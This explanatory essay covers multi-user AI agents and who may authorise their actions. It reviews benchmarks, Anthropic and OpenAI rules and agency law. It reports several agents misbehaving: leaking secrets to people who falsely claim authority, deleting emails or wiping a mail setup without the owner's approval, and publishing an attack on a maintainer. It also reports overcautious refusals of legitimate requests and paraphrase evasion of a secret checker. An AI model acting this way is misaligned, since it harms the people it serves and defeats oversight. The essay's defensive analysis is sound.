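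When the software supplied no information about authority, the two versions looked identical to the model, so it could get both right only by chance. When the software labelled each document's source and listed the permissions, the models refused 86% of unauthorised requests, up from 40%. They accepted false claims of authority inside documents in 25 of 300 runs, and six of the ten models never accepted one. This supports the idea that an agent should rely on what the software has verified rather than on claims of authority in a message.

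For some scenarios in their benchmark, Siu and colleagues assume that the agent should carry out a request in a verified colleague's document. That is reasonable if the company lets colleagues give the agent tasks, but it would be wrong for an agent like Ash, which worked for one person. Even with a verified name, Aditya would not have been entitled to Chris's emails.

Labels also didn't make the models more willing to carry out authorised requests. Even with full information, the models failed to complete about 37% of these requests, sometimes because the material looked sensitive. Jarvis was right to refuse when a stranger asked directly for a Social Security number, but the same refusal would be a nuisance if Danny needed the number for a form.

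*Your Agent, Their Asset* proposes that before an agent takes an action with real consequences, it should check whether it can trace the action to "a clear, specific instruction from the owner". If it can't, it should check what the owner wants. Under this rule, Aditya's request for the emails and Natalie's request to wipe the mail setup would both have gone to Chris. Danny could have had his number as soon as Jarvis had verified his account.

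## Muses-Bench: ranking several people's instructions

Ash and Jarvis each had a single owner to ask. In Ben's channel, several people can legitimately give an agent work, so it needs a way to choose between them when they want different things. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested language models on this with a benchmark called Muses-Bench. It places a model among simulated colleagues, tells it who has authority or access, and scores what it does for them. The version of 11 November 2026 covers 26 models.

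### Why models know only one user

Developers usually train a chat model on example requests paired with good answers, to make those answers more probable. Yang and colleagues point out that these examples label everything people type as "user" and supply one answer. In a later stage, people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second model to predict their choices by giving each answer a single score. If Ana would prefer one answer and Ben another, the score can only reflect something like an average user's taste.

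A model trained this way can still usually tell Ana's messages from Ben's if the text it receives shows who wrote each one. But this training doesn't teach it that Ben has more authority over launch dates, so whoever runs the agent has to supply that information. Agents' memory systems have the same limitation. Designers have built them around one-to-one conversations, as Yang, Lai and colleagues note in *GroupMemBench*.

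Developers train models to rank some instructions. In *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that OpenAI's ranking has only five fixed levels. The administrators, moderators and ordinary members of a group chat all share the "user" level. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested models on tasks with up to 12 numbered priority levels, with lower numbers taking precedence. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 42.7% of the tasks entirely right. GPT-5.4 scored 39.4%, although OpenAI had reported over 99% for GPT-5 on tests with only two levels.

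Those models date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better. The test also leaves out the harder half of the problem, which is working out who deserves priority. Zhang and colleagues assigned the numbers at random, but in Ben's channel somebody has to work out the priorities before the agent can respect them.

### The weighted sum and its two rules

Yang and colleagues treat serving several people as a decision problem. The agent should choose the response that makes this sum as large as possible:

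w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

The symbols have these meanings:

- n is the number of users, and i stands for any one of them.
- Uᵢ is user i's utility, which measures how well the response serves that person.
- wᵢ is the weight the agent gives to user i's utility. It depends on pᵢ, the person's level of authority.
- Cᵢ is user i's private context, such as a calendar that the others can't see, and C^share is the context that everybody shares. Both affect how useful a response is.

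Two rules limit the choice. An access rule forbids the agent from disclosing restricted information to anyone without permission, no matter how much doing so would raise the sum. A precedence rule settles conflicts in favour of the person with more authority.

Suppose Ana is a vice-president, at level 8, and writes "put 10 June on the roadmap". Ben is a product manager, at level 6, and writes "leave the roadmap alone until tomorrow". If the weights are proportional to the levels, Ana's is 8/14, or about 0.57, and Ben's is 6/14, or about 0.43. The agent has three possible responses. Assume these utilities:

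| Response | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enter 10 June | 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Leave the roadmap alone and ask Ben for a date | 0.5 | 1 | 0.71 |
| Enter 10 June and show Ben the confidential budget that explains it | 1 | 0.5 | 0.79 |

The last response has the highest sum, but the access rule excludes it because Ben isn't allowed to see the budget. Of the other two, asking Ben has the higher sum. But Ana outranks Ben and their instructions conflict, so the precedence rule makes the agent enter 10 June regardless of the weights, even though that response has the lowest sum of the three.

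Weighted sums of this kind go back to the economist John Harsanyi. *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) explains his theorem using Pareto-optimal policies, which can't be changed to benefit one person without making another worse off. If the principals have the same beliefs about what each policy will lead to, a Pareto-optimal policy maximises a weighted sum with fixed weights.

Critch and Russell show that giving each person's interests a fixed weight fails when their beliefs differ. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure the cake is red, and Bob is 90% sure it is green. Splitting it gives each of them 20. If they instead agree to give Alice the whole cake if it is red and Bob the whole cake if it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. A robot with fixed weights can't carry out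 this agreement, because the agreement requires favouring whoever turns out to be right.

Ana and Ben could easily disagree in this way about whether the product will be ready by 10 June. But an agent that gave more weight to the better forecaster would be following a theory of fair bargains rather than a theory of permission. Being wrong about the last release doesn't take away Ben's authority over the roadmap.

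People may also misstate what they want. Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that principals may act strategically when a robot serves several of them. Ana could mark every request as urgent, for instance. In a follow-up, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) find in *Multi-Principal Assistance Games* that people's own work reveals their preferences if they have to earn enough of the reward themselves. This helps little with Ana's request, which takes her one line of typing.

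### How the three tests work

The test of conflicting instructions has two parts, each with two to ten users. In 304 scenarios, the model decides whose requests to accept. Its score, called F₁, falls when it accepts requests it should have rejected or rejects requests it should have accepted. In another 1,298 scenarios, the model writes a response, and a program checks requirements such as length or a fixed closing phrase. If two people demand different closing phrases, for example, the model should use the one from the person with more authority. Its execution accuracy is the share of applicable requirements that it meets.

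The access test has 216 scenarios. The model receives a secret, such as a password, and a list of the people who may have it. Some people who aren't on the list try to get it by falsely claiming authorisation, applying pressure or playing a role, much as people did to the agents on the Discord server. Privacy is the share of unauthorised people who don't get the secret, and utility is the share of authorised people who do. A model that refuses everybody would score 100 for privacy and 0 for utility.

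The meeting test also has 216 scenarios. In each, the model has to find a time that suits everyone whose attendance is required. People state their availability at the start in half of the scenarios, and the model has to ask for it in the rest.

Yang and colleagues asked people to rate 60 cases from the access and meeting tests, and the raters found them fairly plausible, with an average score of 4.18 out of 5. The users are still simulated, though, and don't bear the consequences of mistakes such as a wrong launch date.

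### Results for 26 models

GLM-5.3, a model with public weights from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, had the highest average across the five scores, at 90.5. Claude Sonnet 5 followed with 87.0, then Gemini 3 Pro with 85.6. Yang and colleagues did not test Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4, the leading public models by December 2026, so these figures don't show how well the best current models do.

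Almost every model was less accurate when users' requests conflicted. GLM-5.3 fell only from 94.2 to 91.2, but GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 94.2 to 86.8, and Qwen3.5-397B from 92.4 to 82.0. Selecting the right instruction and executing it are separate skills. Grok 3 Mini scored 68.2 on selection but 88.4 on execution, while the small model Qwen3-4B scored 83.8 on selection and 57.9 on execution.

The access test shows why a privacy score should be read alongside a utility score. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 99.9 for privacy but 60.4 for utility, so it kept the secret from nearly everyone who shouldn't have it, but also from about four in ten of those who should. Claude Sonnet 5 scored higher for utility, at 84.1, but lower for privacy, at 91.1. In the salary case, a model like GPT-5.6 Sol might well refuse to tell Ben the figures even in a private message.

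*Whose Side Is Your Agent On?* (Li and Shi, 2026) found a similar trade-off in agents that represent one person against another, for example by selling a car without revealing the owner's lowest price. Three of the 13 models tested failed in more than half of all cases, mostly because they refused their own principal's reasonable requests. Better prompts and further training reduced either leaks or refusals but increased the other. Li and Shi suspect that this reflects a structural limit. On Muses-Bench, however, GLM-5.3 scored higher than Claude Sonnet 5 on both privacy (98.1) and utility (92.9), so at least some models have room to improve on both.

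Privacy scores also fell as conversations went on. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 99.7 in the first round and 91.1 in the tenth, so a single-question test would have rated it almost perfect. The older Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 98.6 to 77.8 between its first and last replies while its utility rose slightly, which suggests that it became more willing to share with anyone who kept asking. The even older Claude 3.5 Haiku told an attacker that it couldn't give direct access to a vault, then disclosed the session ID that the rule was meant to protect.

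The presence of other people also mattered, and its effect varied by model. When Yang and colleagues reran conversations without the other users, Claude Sonnet 4.5 leaked less, but GPT-5.2, which had never leaked in a group, disclosed secrets in 32% of conversations when alone with an attacker. GPT-5.2's utility to authorised users also rose from 60.3 to 99.5 when it was alone with them. A company that tests an agent only in channels could therefore misjudge how it behaves in direct messages.

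Scheduling meetings was the hardest test. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 80.1% of cases, and no other model reached 75%. In one conversation, Llama 3 70B announced an agreement to meet on Wednesday at 10:30, although Rupert, a required participant, had said he couldn't come then. The success rates of four models rose by 15 to 32 percentage points when a single organiser answered for everybody, with the same calendars and constraints. Most of the difficulty therefore lies in keeping track of several people rather than in finding a free slot.

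### Stating the policy and filtering requests

Yang and colleagues tried two remedies. The first described the policy more clearly by adding to the prompt a register of each user's verified identity, role and authority, and a procedure for resolving conflicts. The second was a filter outside the model that removed every request except those from the people with the most authority. The table gives execution accuracy before and after each change.

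| Model | Policy stated in the prompt | Requests filtered beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73.7 → 68.0 | No result |
| GPT-5.2 | 77.9 → 81.4 | No result |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.5 → 45.5 | 49.5 → 64.8 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.2 → 67.5 | 60.3 → 55.2 |

When the policy was stated, Qwen3-30B did clearly better and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did clearly worse. The changes for the other two models were small enough to be due to chance. With the filter, GPT-4o mini did much better, but Qwen3-30B did somewhat worse, perhaps because the deleted messages contained context it needed.

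These results look less encouraging than those of Siu and colleagues, whose labels made models refuse unauthorised requests much more often, but the two studies tested different remedies. Siu and colleagues' labels gave the models facts they had lacked, whereas the ordinary Muses-Bench prompt already gives each user's authority level, and the remedy tested there only repeated it at greater length.

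The filter is also more of an experiment than a product, because it relies on the benchmark's own list of who ranks highest. A real filter would need another source for that ranking. If Ana outranked Ben, the filter would delete his "leave the roadmap alone" in his own channel before the agent could read it, and the agent would lose its best evidence about whose date it was.

### Harness-MU: rules outside the model

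Fan, Nie and Dai (2026), in *Harness-MU*, go further and surround the model with software that enforces the rules. Published in June, their system handles a group's requests in four stages:

1. The Gatekeeper, an ordinary program, reads the stated policy and records each person's authority and which secrets they may have.
2. The Mediator, a language model, plans how to treat each person, for example by granting a request, deferring it, or refusing it and offering other help. It may not change anyone's authority.
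3. A separate Worker, also a language model, writes to each person without seeing the others' conversations, so an attacker can't slip instructions into a colleague's conversation.
4. The ComplianceChecker, another ordinary program, searches each reply for secrets. If it finds one that the recipient may not have, it replaces the reply with a refusal. In the instruction test, it reports unmet requirements so that the system can revise the answer.

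Fan and colleagues tried this with four models on the access and instruction tests. Privacy reached 100% for all four. Utility rose from 59.7% to 98.9% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 25.7% to 58.9% for GPT-4.1 nano, a small, older model. When instructions conflicted, accuracy rose from 87.0% to 97.4% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro and from 30.9% to 78.1% for GPT-4.1 nano.

The perfect privacy score is less impressive than it looks, because the checker and the score use the same method. Both search a reply for the exact text of the secret, ignoring capitalization, so the checker removes any leak that would lower the score. Neither would detect a paraphrase, so if the protected text were "£61,000", an agent could write "sixty-one thousand pounds" and still pass. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that attackers could disguise a secret to get past this check.

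DeepSeek's privacy score was 93.2% before the check, so some of the Workers writing to unauthorised people had presumably received the secret. Withholding it from them, as Slack's search limits do, would be a simpler improvement and would also stop paraphrases.

The gains in usefulness are better evidence for the design. Separate conversations and clearer plans probably account for most of these gains, because the checker never turned a refusal into an answer. They probably also account for most of the gain on the instruction test, even though the checker there uses the same requirements the benchmark uses to score the answer. GPT-4.1 nano had already reached 71.6% on that test before any revision, more than double its original score. The size of DeepSeek's gain is less certain, because Yang and colleagues, who used a different model to play the users, measured its ordinary utility at 78.2,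 well above the 59.7 that Fan and colleagues started from.

All this takes more computing. In the access test, DeepSeek needed about 51 model calls per scenario instead of six, and five times as many tokens. It still finished slightly sooner, because the Workers ran in parallel.

Harness-MU writes a separate reply to each person, so it can tell Ben the salaries and refuse to tell the designers. That is impossible in Ben's channel, where all of them can read the same thread. Fan and colleagues did not try the meeting test, in which people have to respond to one another's constraints and complete separation would be less useful.

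### Rank and authority over a subject

Muses-Bench bases its authority levels on job titles. Chief executives are at level 9 or 10, vice-presidents at 8, managers at 6, senior engineers at 4, junior engineers at 2 and interns at 1. Harness-MU also gives priority to instructions from the highest level. Ranking instructions this way gives the tests clear right answers, but it is a poor account of who may decide what.

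Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, authority comes from the principal, not from rank, so a principal can give different people authority over different matters. A company may let its chief executive negotiate a merger and an engineer decide whether a release is safe, regardless of which of them ranks higher.

American government purchasing works this way. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation's *1.602-1 Authority* (2026), contracting officers can bind the government only within the authority delegated to them. They must receive the limits of that authority in writing, and the public must be able to find those limits. A more senior official without such a delegation can't sign a contract merely because they outrank the contracting officer.

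Rank still matters, because a company that appoints a chief executive shows that she may do what chief executives ordinarily do. She can probably overrule the engineer or give the decision to somebody else. But if she tells an agent to publish the release, she may not know the engineer has put it on hold. A human assistant would mention the hold before publishing, whereas an agent that only compared their levels, 10 and 4, would go ahead.

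Yang and colleagues accept much of this. They call the fixed hierarchy "a benchmark parameter, not a recommendation", and write that real systems should base authority on explicit policies on ownership, delegation and consent. They also want users to be able to contest an agent's decision, and warn that relying on seniority alone could reinforce existing power inequalities.

To separate authority from job titles, one Muses-Bench experiment gave the most authority to the person with the most junior title. The models were told that authority followed ownership of the task. Three of the four models did about as well as before. Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 70.3 to 63.6, which suggests that it partly relied on seniority even when told not to. Overall, the result is encouraging because it means models can often follow a rule other than rank if someone states it.

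Even in that experiment, each person has one level for the whole scenario. Ana and Ben need at least two each, because their authority depends on the subject. Ana might have level 8 for advertising and 2 for launch dates, while Ben has the reverse. In the earlier example, Ben's instruction to "leave the roadmap alone until tomorrow" would then take precedence, and the agent would ask him for the date. Ana's instructions would still take precedence in a dispute over the launch advertisement.

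Another question is whose utility belongs in the sum. Where the company is the only principal, as with Claude Tag's shared accounts, the sum should contain the company's utility, not Ana's and Ben's. The review *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others* (2026) lists conflicts among several principals as a problem for future research, although designers can already link a user's identity to a record of permissions.

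Muses-Bench's access test comes closer to agency law than its instruction test does. In the access test, each secret has a list of people who may see it, regardless of rank, so an intern on the list gets a password that an unlisted chief executive can't. Companies already keep such lists for files because the software requires them. Few write down who may set launch dates, so an agent will often have to infer this from what people in the channel have said and done.

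## Rules for inferring permission to act, speak and publish

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules on whose instructions their models should follow. Both wrote mainly about a product and its users, so their rules don't fit Ben's channel very well. Agency law has a more developed method for interpreting a vague request, but it deals with the person who made the request and gives little guidance on the host.

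### Anthropic's constitution: users with different authority

Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models defines a principal as someone whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it acts. The three kinds are Anthropic itself, operators (the companies and developers that build products with Claude) and users (the people who write to Claude in those products). Claude should generally trust them in that order, although users keep some protections that an operator can't remove. A person's role in the conversation determines which kind they are, so a developer who uses their own app is both operator and user.

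By default, Claude should treat a user like a reasonably trusted adult member of the public, so Ana and Ben have the same standing on every subject. But an operator can tell Claude how to prioritise users and give them authority over different matters. In Anthropic's example, one user is in charge of a project's design and another of its resources. Anthropic compares this to how complex human organisations work, and it is much closer to agency law than the single level per person in Muses-Bench. If the IT department wrote "The product team sets launch dates, and marketing sets advertising", Claude would know whom to follow on each.

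Everyone else in a conversation is a non-principal. Claude should be honest and considerate towards non-principals, but treat their instructions as information. If Ana shows Claude an email that contains an order to delete a file, Claude should notice the order and decide what to do based on what Ana wants.

The constitution has no separate role for a host. Ben is a user when he replies to Claude in a channel where anyone can direct it, and a non-principal when Claude is working with Ana's own connectors, but he has the same authority over the launch date in both cases. Claude can still reach the right result by treating his "leave the roadmap alone" as evidence of what Ana may authorise. A model that took "information, not instructions" to mean "safe to ignore" would overlook that evidence.

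Anthropic also says that if another AI agent relays an approval it had no authority to give, Claude should treat the message as a report that somebody approved, not as the approval itself. The same applies to Ana's "Ben's fine with 10 June", which may well be true but is still Ana's account of what Ben thinks.

### OpenAI's Model Spec: the chain of command

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the edition dated 27 October 2025, OpenAI (2025) ranked instructions by where they come from:

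1. root rules, which only the Model Spec itself can contain;
2. system messages from OpenAI;
3. developers' instructions;
4. users' instructions;
5. guidelines, which are weak defaults that context can override.

OpenAI's Model Spec gives quoted text, attached files and tool outputs no authority by default. OpenAI published a revised edition on 29 October 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two editions and found the hierarchy of authority fundamentally unchanged.

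Within one level, a later instruction replaces an earlier one that it contradicts. This is sensible in a private chat because it lets a person change their mind. In a channel, it would let Ana overrule Ben just by typing last. If Ben writes "leave the roadmap alone" and Ana answers "no, go ahead", the agent would follow Ana, because both are users and her message is later.

Ben's authority also depends on how the software delivers the thread to the model. His message ranks equally with Ana's if it arrives as a user message, but has no authority if the agent fetches the thread with a search tool. A developer could avoid both problems by telling the model who decides what, once someone at the company has written that down.

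OpenAI lets a model follow some instructions it finds in other material, because users often want this. Someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature presumably expects it to obey the project's instruction file. Under the 2025 edition, the model should ignore instructions unrelated to the task, follow those that the user clearly intended and that carry little risk, and ask about any that might be intended but could have serious side effects. Otherwise, it should make its best guess and say prominently that it did.

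A pinned note in Ben's channel that says "Ask Ben before changing the roadmap" matters because of who controls the page, even if Ana would prefer the agent to ignore it. OpenAI's test of what the user would want therefore doesn't fit the note, although the note looks a lot like a project's instruction file. Following the note also means doing less, so the agent can do so fairly safely even before checking who wrote it. But someone could abuse such a note, for example by writing "AI agents must not read this thread" to hide a mistake, so the agent should tell Ana about the note instead of silently obeying it.

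### Side effects on people who aren't users

In September 2025, OpenAI added a rule that an agent must work within an agreed scope. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) compare this to a consultant working under a contract that lists permitted actions, subgoals and costs. The agreement can be implicit, which makes it similar to implied authority. For example, if the model is asked to book a business trip to London, it should first list the flights, hotel and transfers it intends to book and propose a budget of $4,000. Only the original user or developer can widen the scope, and the model must stay within it even when going further would clearly help the user.

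Within that scope, the model should prefer actions that cause little disruption "to the user, as well as non-users" and that it can undo without help. If asked to delete old promotional emails, it should offer to archive them instead. For Ana's request, these rules favour a reply over an edit and an edit over an announcement. They would not by themselves stop the edit, because Ana and the agent could agree, without involving Ben, on a scope that includes his page.

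The 2026 revision moved the rule on side effects from root level to user level, so a user can now explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets the change but also reports an AI model's opinion that it makes no practical difference, given what users could already do. That is probably right in a private workspace, but in a shared one Ana could write "don't worry about side effects" and waive a protection that mainly benefits Ben.

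Other parts of the revision help people in Ben's position. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports a new default of following relevant social norms and a new section on using context to understand what people intend. Loupia's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* (2026) describes one of the new examples, in which a user asks ChatGPT to write to colleagues about changing a restaurant. ChatGPT should leave out her pregnancy, which she had mentioned in another conversation.

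This is a simpler form of the salary problem, since the model knows something relevant that it shouldn't reveal to the readers. But the secret here is the user's own, and few people would get the answer wrong. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new examples, so many reasons support the same answer that a model doesn't learn what to do in difficult cases. In a harder example, the user would ask the model to mention a colleague's pregnancy in the message.

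Under the revision, the model may also point out what a user might think on reflection, but must not treat "its prediction of what the user might eventually decide" as a decision. The same should hold for hosts, which matters for Ana's request. An agent might be 95% sure that Ben will choose 10 June and be right, but if it writes "The launch is on 10 June" before he chooses, it reports a decision that nobody has made.

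### How an agent in law reads an instruction

OpenAI's *our approach to the model spec* says that agents have to fill in details that their instructions leave out. Human agents have to do this too, and § 2.02 of the American Law Institute's Restatement gives courts a standard for judging the result.

The agent's authority extends to what the principal's purpose requires. OpenCasebook gives the example of someone told to repair a car's brakes, who doesn't need separate permission to use a half-inch socket and turn it anticlockwise. The same instruction does not authorise opening a laboratory to develop new braking technology. In another example, the owner of a bike shop asks an assistant for a cup of coffee, and the assistant charges a $12,000 Italian espresso machine to the owner's account so that there will always be good coffee. Both the laboratory and the machine serve a larger aim that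 the principal may really have, but a request authorises only the smaller steps needed to carry it out. Ana presumably wants a well-coordinated launch, but an agent that took that as its task could justify almost anything.

Custom gives ordinary words a more exact meaning, as when a client tells an auctioneer to sell. A summoned agent may face two customs at once. For example, anyone in marketing might be allowed to correct a date in the shared calendar, while Ben's product team changes dates only at its Monday meeting. Marketing's custom helps the agent understand what Ana means by "sort out", but whether the page may change before Monday depends on the product team's custom.

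Ana's earlier requests are the agent's best guide to her vocabulary, but the agent can't infer from them what Ben's team accepts.

Circumstances can also change after the request. The test, as OpenCasebook reproduces it, is what the agent reasonably understands "when the agent determines how to act", and an agent has a duty to read its instructions in light of what the principal wants now. A person running an errand usually acts within the hour, but an AI agent may work for days or, as in the Mattermost example, wait two weeks for an approval. It should therefore reread the thread just before any step that other people will notice.

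Section 2.02 contains no separate duty to ask, but its reasonableness standard often leads to one. A reasonable person who sees that an instruction has two meanings, and that the principal is at the next desk, would ask which one is right. OpenAI similarly advises its models to ask before a potentially costly action if an instruction seems mistaken or its source is unclear.

This method mostly involves interpreting the words of one person, the principal. It can show that Ana wants the roadmap changed, but asking her more questions may not settle whether she is entitled to have it changed.

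### A procedure for a summoned agent

The two rulebooks and the law can be combined into five steps:

1. Identify everyone who might be a principal for this act, and the host. The candidates are usually the summoner and the organisation that deployed the agent. The agent should take identities from account IDs that the software has verified.
2. Find out what each of them has shown about this kind of act. Direct instructions and refusals count most, followed by standing rules, then past reactions and custom. If the person who controls the place or the page has refused, the agent stops unless someone entitled to overrule them has done so.
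3. Classify the act as reading, replying, changing or publishing. If the request needs several acts, each one gets its own answer. An edit that automatically notifies every department counts as publishing.
4. Check who will see the result and whether the agent can undo it. Restoring an old version of a page undoes the edit, but not the plans that readers have made in the meantime.
5. Act if the agent has good evidence of permission from everyone whose permission the act needs. If the summoner's request covers the work but perhaps not sending it, prepare a private draft. If someone else's permission is in doubt, ask the person who can give it.

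The order matters, particularly for refusals. An agent that went straight to weighing benefits and harms might decide that ignoring Ben's note would save Ana ten minutes and do little harm. Anyone who controls a page would then have to show that an edit is harmful before they could prevent it, although control of a page is meant to let them refuse edits without showing harm.

The categories in the third step are only a rough guide to risk. Reading is usually the safest, but an agent that sends a channel's messages to an outside company in order to read them has disclosed them. Replying in a channel with 2,000 members can be as serious as publishing. The fourth step should catch most of these cases. Software can do much of that step without the model's judgement, by counting a channel's members and detecting guests.

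The agent must also show a private draft only to someone who is allowed to see its contents. If the agent drew on Ben's salary file, showing Ana the draft would itself disclose information from that file.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's revised edition tells the model not to get around a prohibition by delegating or acting indirectly. So if the company's agent isn't allowed to edit the roadmap, it shouldn't ask Ben's agent to do so without explaining that Ben hasn't approved the change.

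### When a question is worth asking

The fifth step leaves open how much doubt justifies a question. A simple rule is to ask when

p × L > c

where p is the chance that the act is unwanted, L is the loss if it is, and c is the cost of the question, including any delay. The loss has to include what the act costs everyone, not only the summoner.

The figures below are invented to show how the rule works. They measure losses and burdens in minutes of people's time. The figure for the announcement is 800 minutes, assuming that 500 employees would each spend a minute reading a correction and five would each spend an hour redoing their plans.

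| Act | Chance unwanted | Loss if unwanted | Expected loss | Cost of asking | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft an answer that only Ana sees | 20% | 1 | 0.2 | 1 | Write it |
| Change the roadmap, with no history of such edits | 25% | 60 | 15 | 3 | Ask Ben |
| Change the roadmap, after many edits that Ben saw and accepted | 2% | 60 | 1.2 | 3 | Change it and say so |
| Announce the date to the company | 30% | 800 | 240 | 5 | Ask Ben |

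The draft and the announcement are about equally likely to be unwanted, and they differ almost entirely in how large the loss would be. For the announcement, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance of a mistake is above 5 ÷ 800, or about 0.6%, so the agent would have to be more than 99% sure to post without asking.

Leaving out other people's losses reverses the result. Suppose Ana herself would spend only ten minutes apologizing for a wrong announcement. An agent that counted only her time would calculate an expected loss of 30% × 10 = 3 minutes, which is less than the five minutes a question takes, so it would post without asking.

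A question prevents a loss only if the person who answers notices the problem. If they notice it with probability r, asking saves r × p × L, so the agent should ask when that exceeds c. The value of r depends on whom the agent asks. Ana can tell the agent whether it has misunderstood her, but if the danger is that Ben disagrees, she is very unlikely to notice, so r is close to zero. In the *Agents of Chaos* study, Ash twice asked for confirmation before wiping its owner's mail setup, but both questions were nearly useless because it asked Natalie rather than its owner.

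One weakness of the rule is that the agent has to estimate p itself. An agent that is confidently wrong about what people want will put p close to zero and never ask. MJ Rathbun, the agent that published an article attacking a matplotlib maintainer, might have calculated that the article was well within its instructions. Some losses also can't be converted into minutes, such as a colleague's salary becoming known or a false accusation against a named person. For acts that risk such losses, the deployer would do better to have software always require human approval, and leave the calculation for ordinary work.

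### Ana's request, worked through

Suppose the company's agent is in Ben's channel, no pinned note mentions launch dates, and any employee can edit the roadmap. One member of Ben's team has written 3 June in the thread and another 10 June. Ana tags the agent and writes "sort out the launch date".

The company is the likely principal, Ana directs the agent within whatever authority the company has given her, and Ben's team is the host. Ana has shown that she wants the confusion to end. The team has shown that it hasn't settled on a date, and nothing suggests that it wants marketing to choose one. The agent can therefore read the thread and the linked documents immediately. It can also reply there, because she asked there and everyone who will see the reply can already see both dates. It might write:

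"This thread gives both 3 June and 10 June, and I can't find a message that settles it. Ben, which is right, and shall I put it on the roadmap?"

That single question covers two acts and goes to the person who can answer both parts. If Ben writes "10 June, go ahead", the agent makes the change and tells Ana. If he writes only "10 June", he has settled the date but hasn't quite approved the edit. The edit is then a much smaller risk, because the page would state the team's own decision, so the agent could reasonably make it and say that it has done so. It still has no reason to announce anything to the company, and doesn't need to ask about doing so, because Ana's request didn't require it.

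Small changes in the facts lead to different results:

- If Ben has pinned a note that says his team makes all changes to the roadmap, the agent shouldn't offer to edit the page. It can still ask him for the date.
- If Ana is in charge of both departments and writes "I've decided on 10 June", she can probably overrule the team. The agent should mention anything she may not know, such as a warning from the testers that the product won't be ready, and then do as she says.
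- If Ben is on holiday, the agent can ask whoever is covering for him. A failure to reply doesn't give it permission to edit, so if nobody answers it should tell Ana that the date is still open.

Deadlines make this harder because waiting has drawbacks too. Suppose Ana's newsletter goes to the printer at five o'clock and nobody on Ben's team is available. The agent can draft the announcement with the words "launching in June", which are true on either date. An agent under time pressure should look for a smaller act like this before concluding that it must guess.

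### Too many questions

One objection is that an agent that keeps asking for permission is hardly worth having. OpenAI partly agrees, writing in the 2025 edition that requiring confirmation for every step "would often be impractical". In tests, both Siu and colleagues and Muses-Bench found overly cautious models that failed to carry out many legitimate requests.

In such cases, though, asking a question would often have been better than refusing. Being told "I can send you this once Dana confirms" delays a person by a few minutes, but a flat refusal forces them to find another way to do the job. The procedure also needs fewer questions than one might expect. Ana's request involved four possible acts but led to only one message, because reading and replying needed no permission beyond hers and the announcement wasn't part of the task.

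The agent can keep working while it waits for an answer. Anthropic's constitution says that pausing a long task for human input can waste a lot of time, and encourages Claude to find a way to ask its question, or to make its choices clear and reversible, while it keeps working. It should pause mainly just before a destructive action. In Ben's channel, the agent could check which other documents mention the launch date while he decides.

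People can also answer common questions in advance. *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (OpenAI, 2026) describes how users of Dots, OpenAI's always-on agents, set Custom Rules on what an agent may do alone. That works well for someone's own email and calendar, but in a shared channel, the person who summons the agent is often the wrong person to write the rule. Ben could save everyone time by writing two rules: "Agents may correct the roadmap to match a date that someone on the product team has confirmed in this channel. Only Ben may approve announcements." The agent could then skip most questions and would know to take the rest to Ben.

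### Approval as a habit

The other objection is that people stop reading what they approve. OpenAI warns that repeated confirmations for trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests", and Slack gives developers a similar warning. These are design warnings and don't measure how quickly the habit forms or how many mistakes get through. But the concern is plausible, since people often click through cookie banners without reading them.

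The formula with r shows the effect of such a habit. Suppose Ben reads carefully and notices nine in ten unwanted acts. On the invented figures, a question about the roadmap then saves 0.9 × 15 = 13.5 minutes and takes three. After weeks of trivial questions, he clicks "yes" without looking and notices only one in ten. The same question now saves 1.5 minutes, less than the three it takes. Asking about the announcement is still worthwhile, because it saves 0.1 × 240 = 24 minutes, but it prevents far less harm than before. An agent that asks about everything therefore makes its important questions less useful.

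The agent should ask few questions, and each should show what is at stake. "Post '10 June' to all 500 employees? Nobody on the product team has confirmed this date" gives the reader a reason to stop, whereas "Proceed?" is easy to approve by reflex. A different button for acts that the agent can't undo might also help, since people would not be repeating the click they use for minor edits.

OpenAI also gives Dots a separate check before they act. Such a check doesn't get tired and could detect that a message is about to go to 500 people or contains a salary, but it can't find out which date Ben prefers. When an act depends on a decision someone hasn't made, the agent still has to ask that person, and its developers have to make sure it waits for the answer. Summer Yue, the Meta safety director, had told her agent to confirm before acting, but it deleted her emails without confirming.
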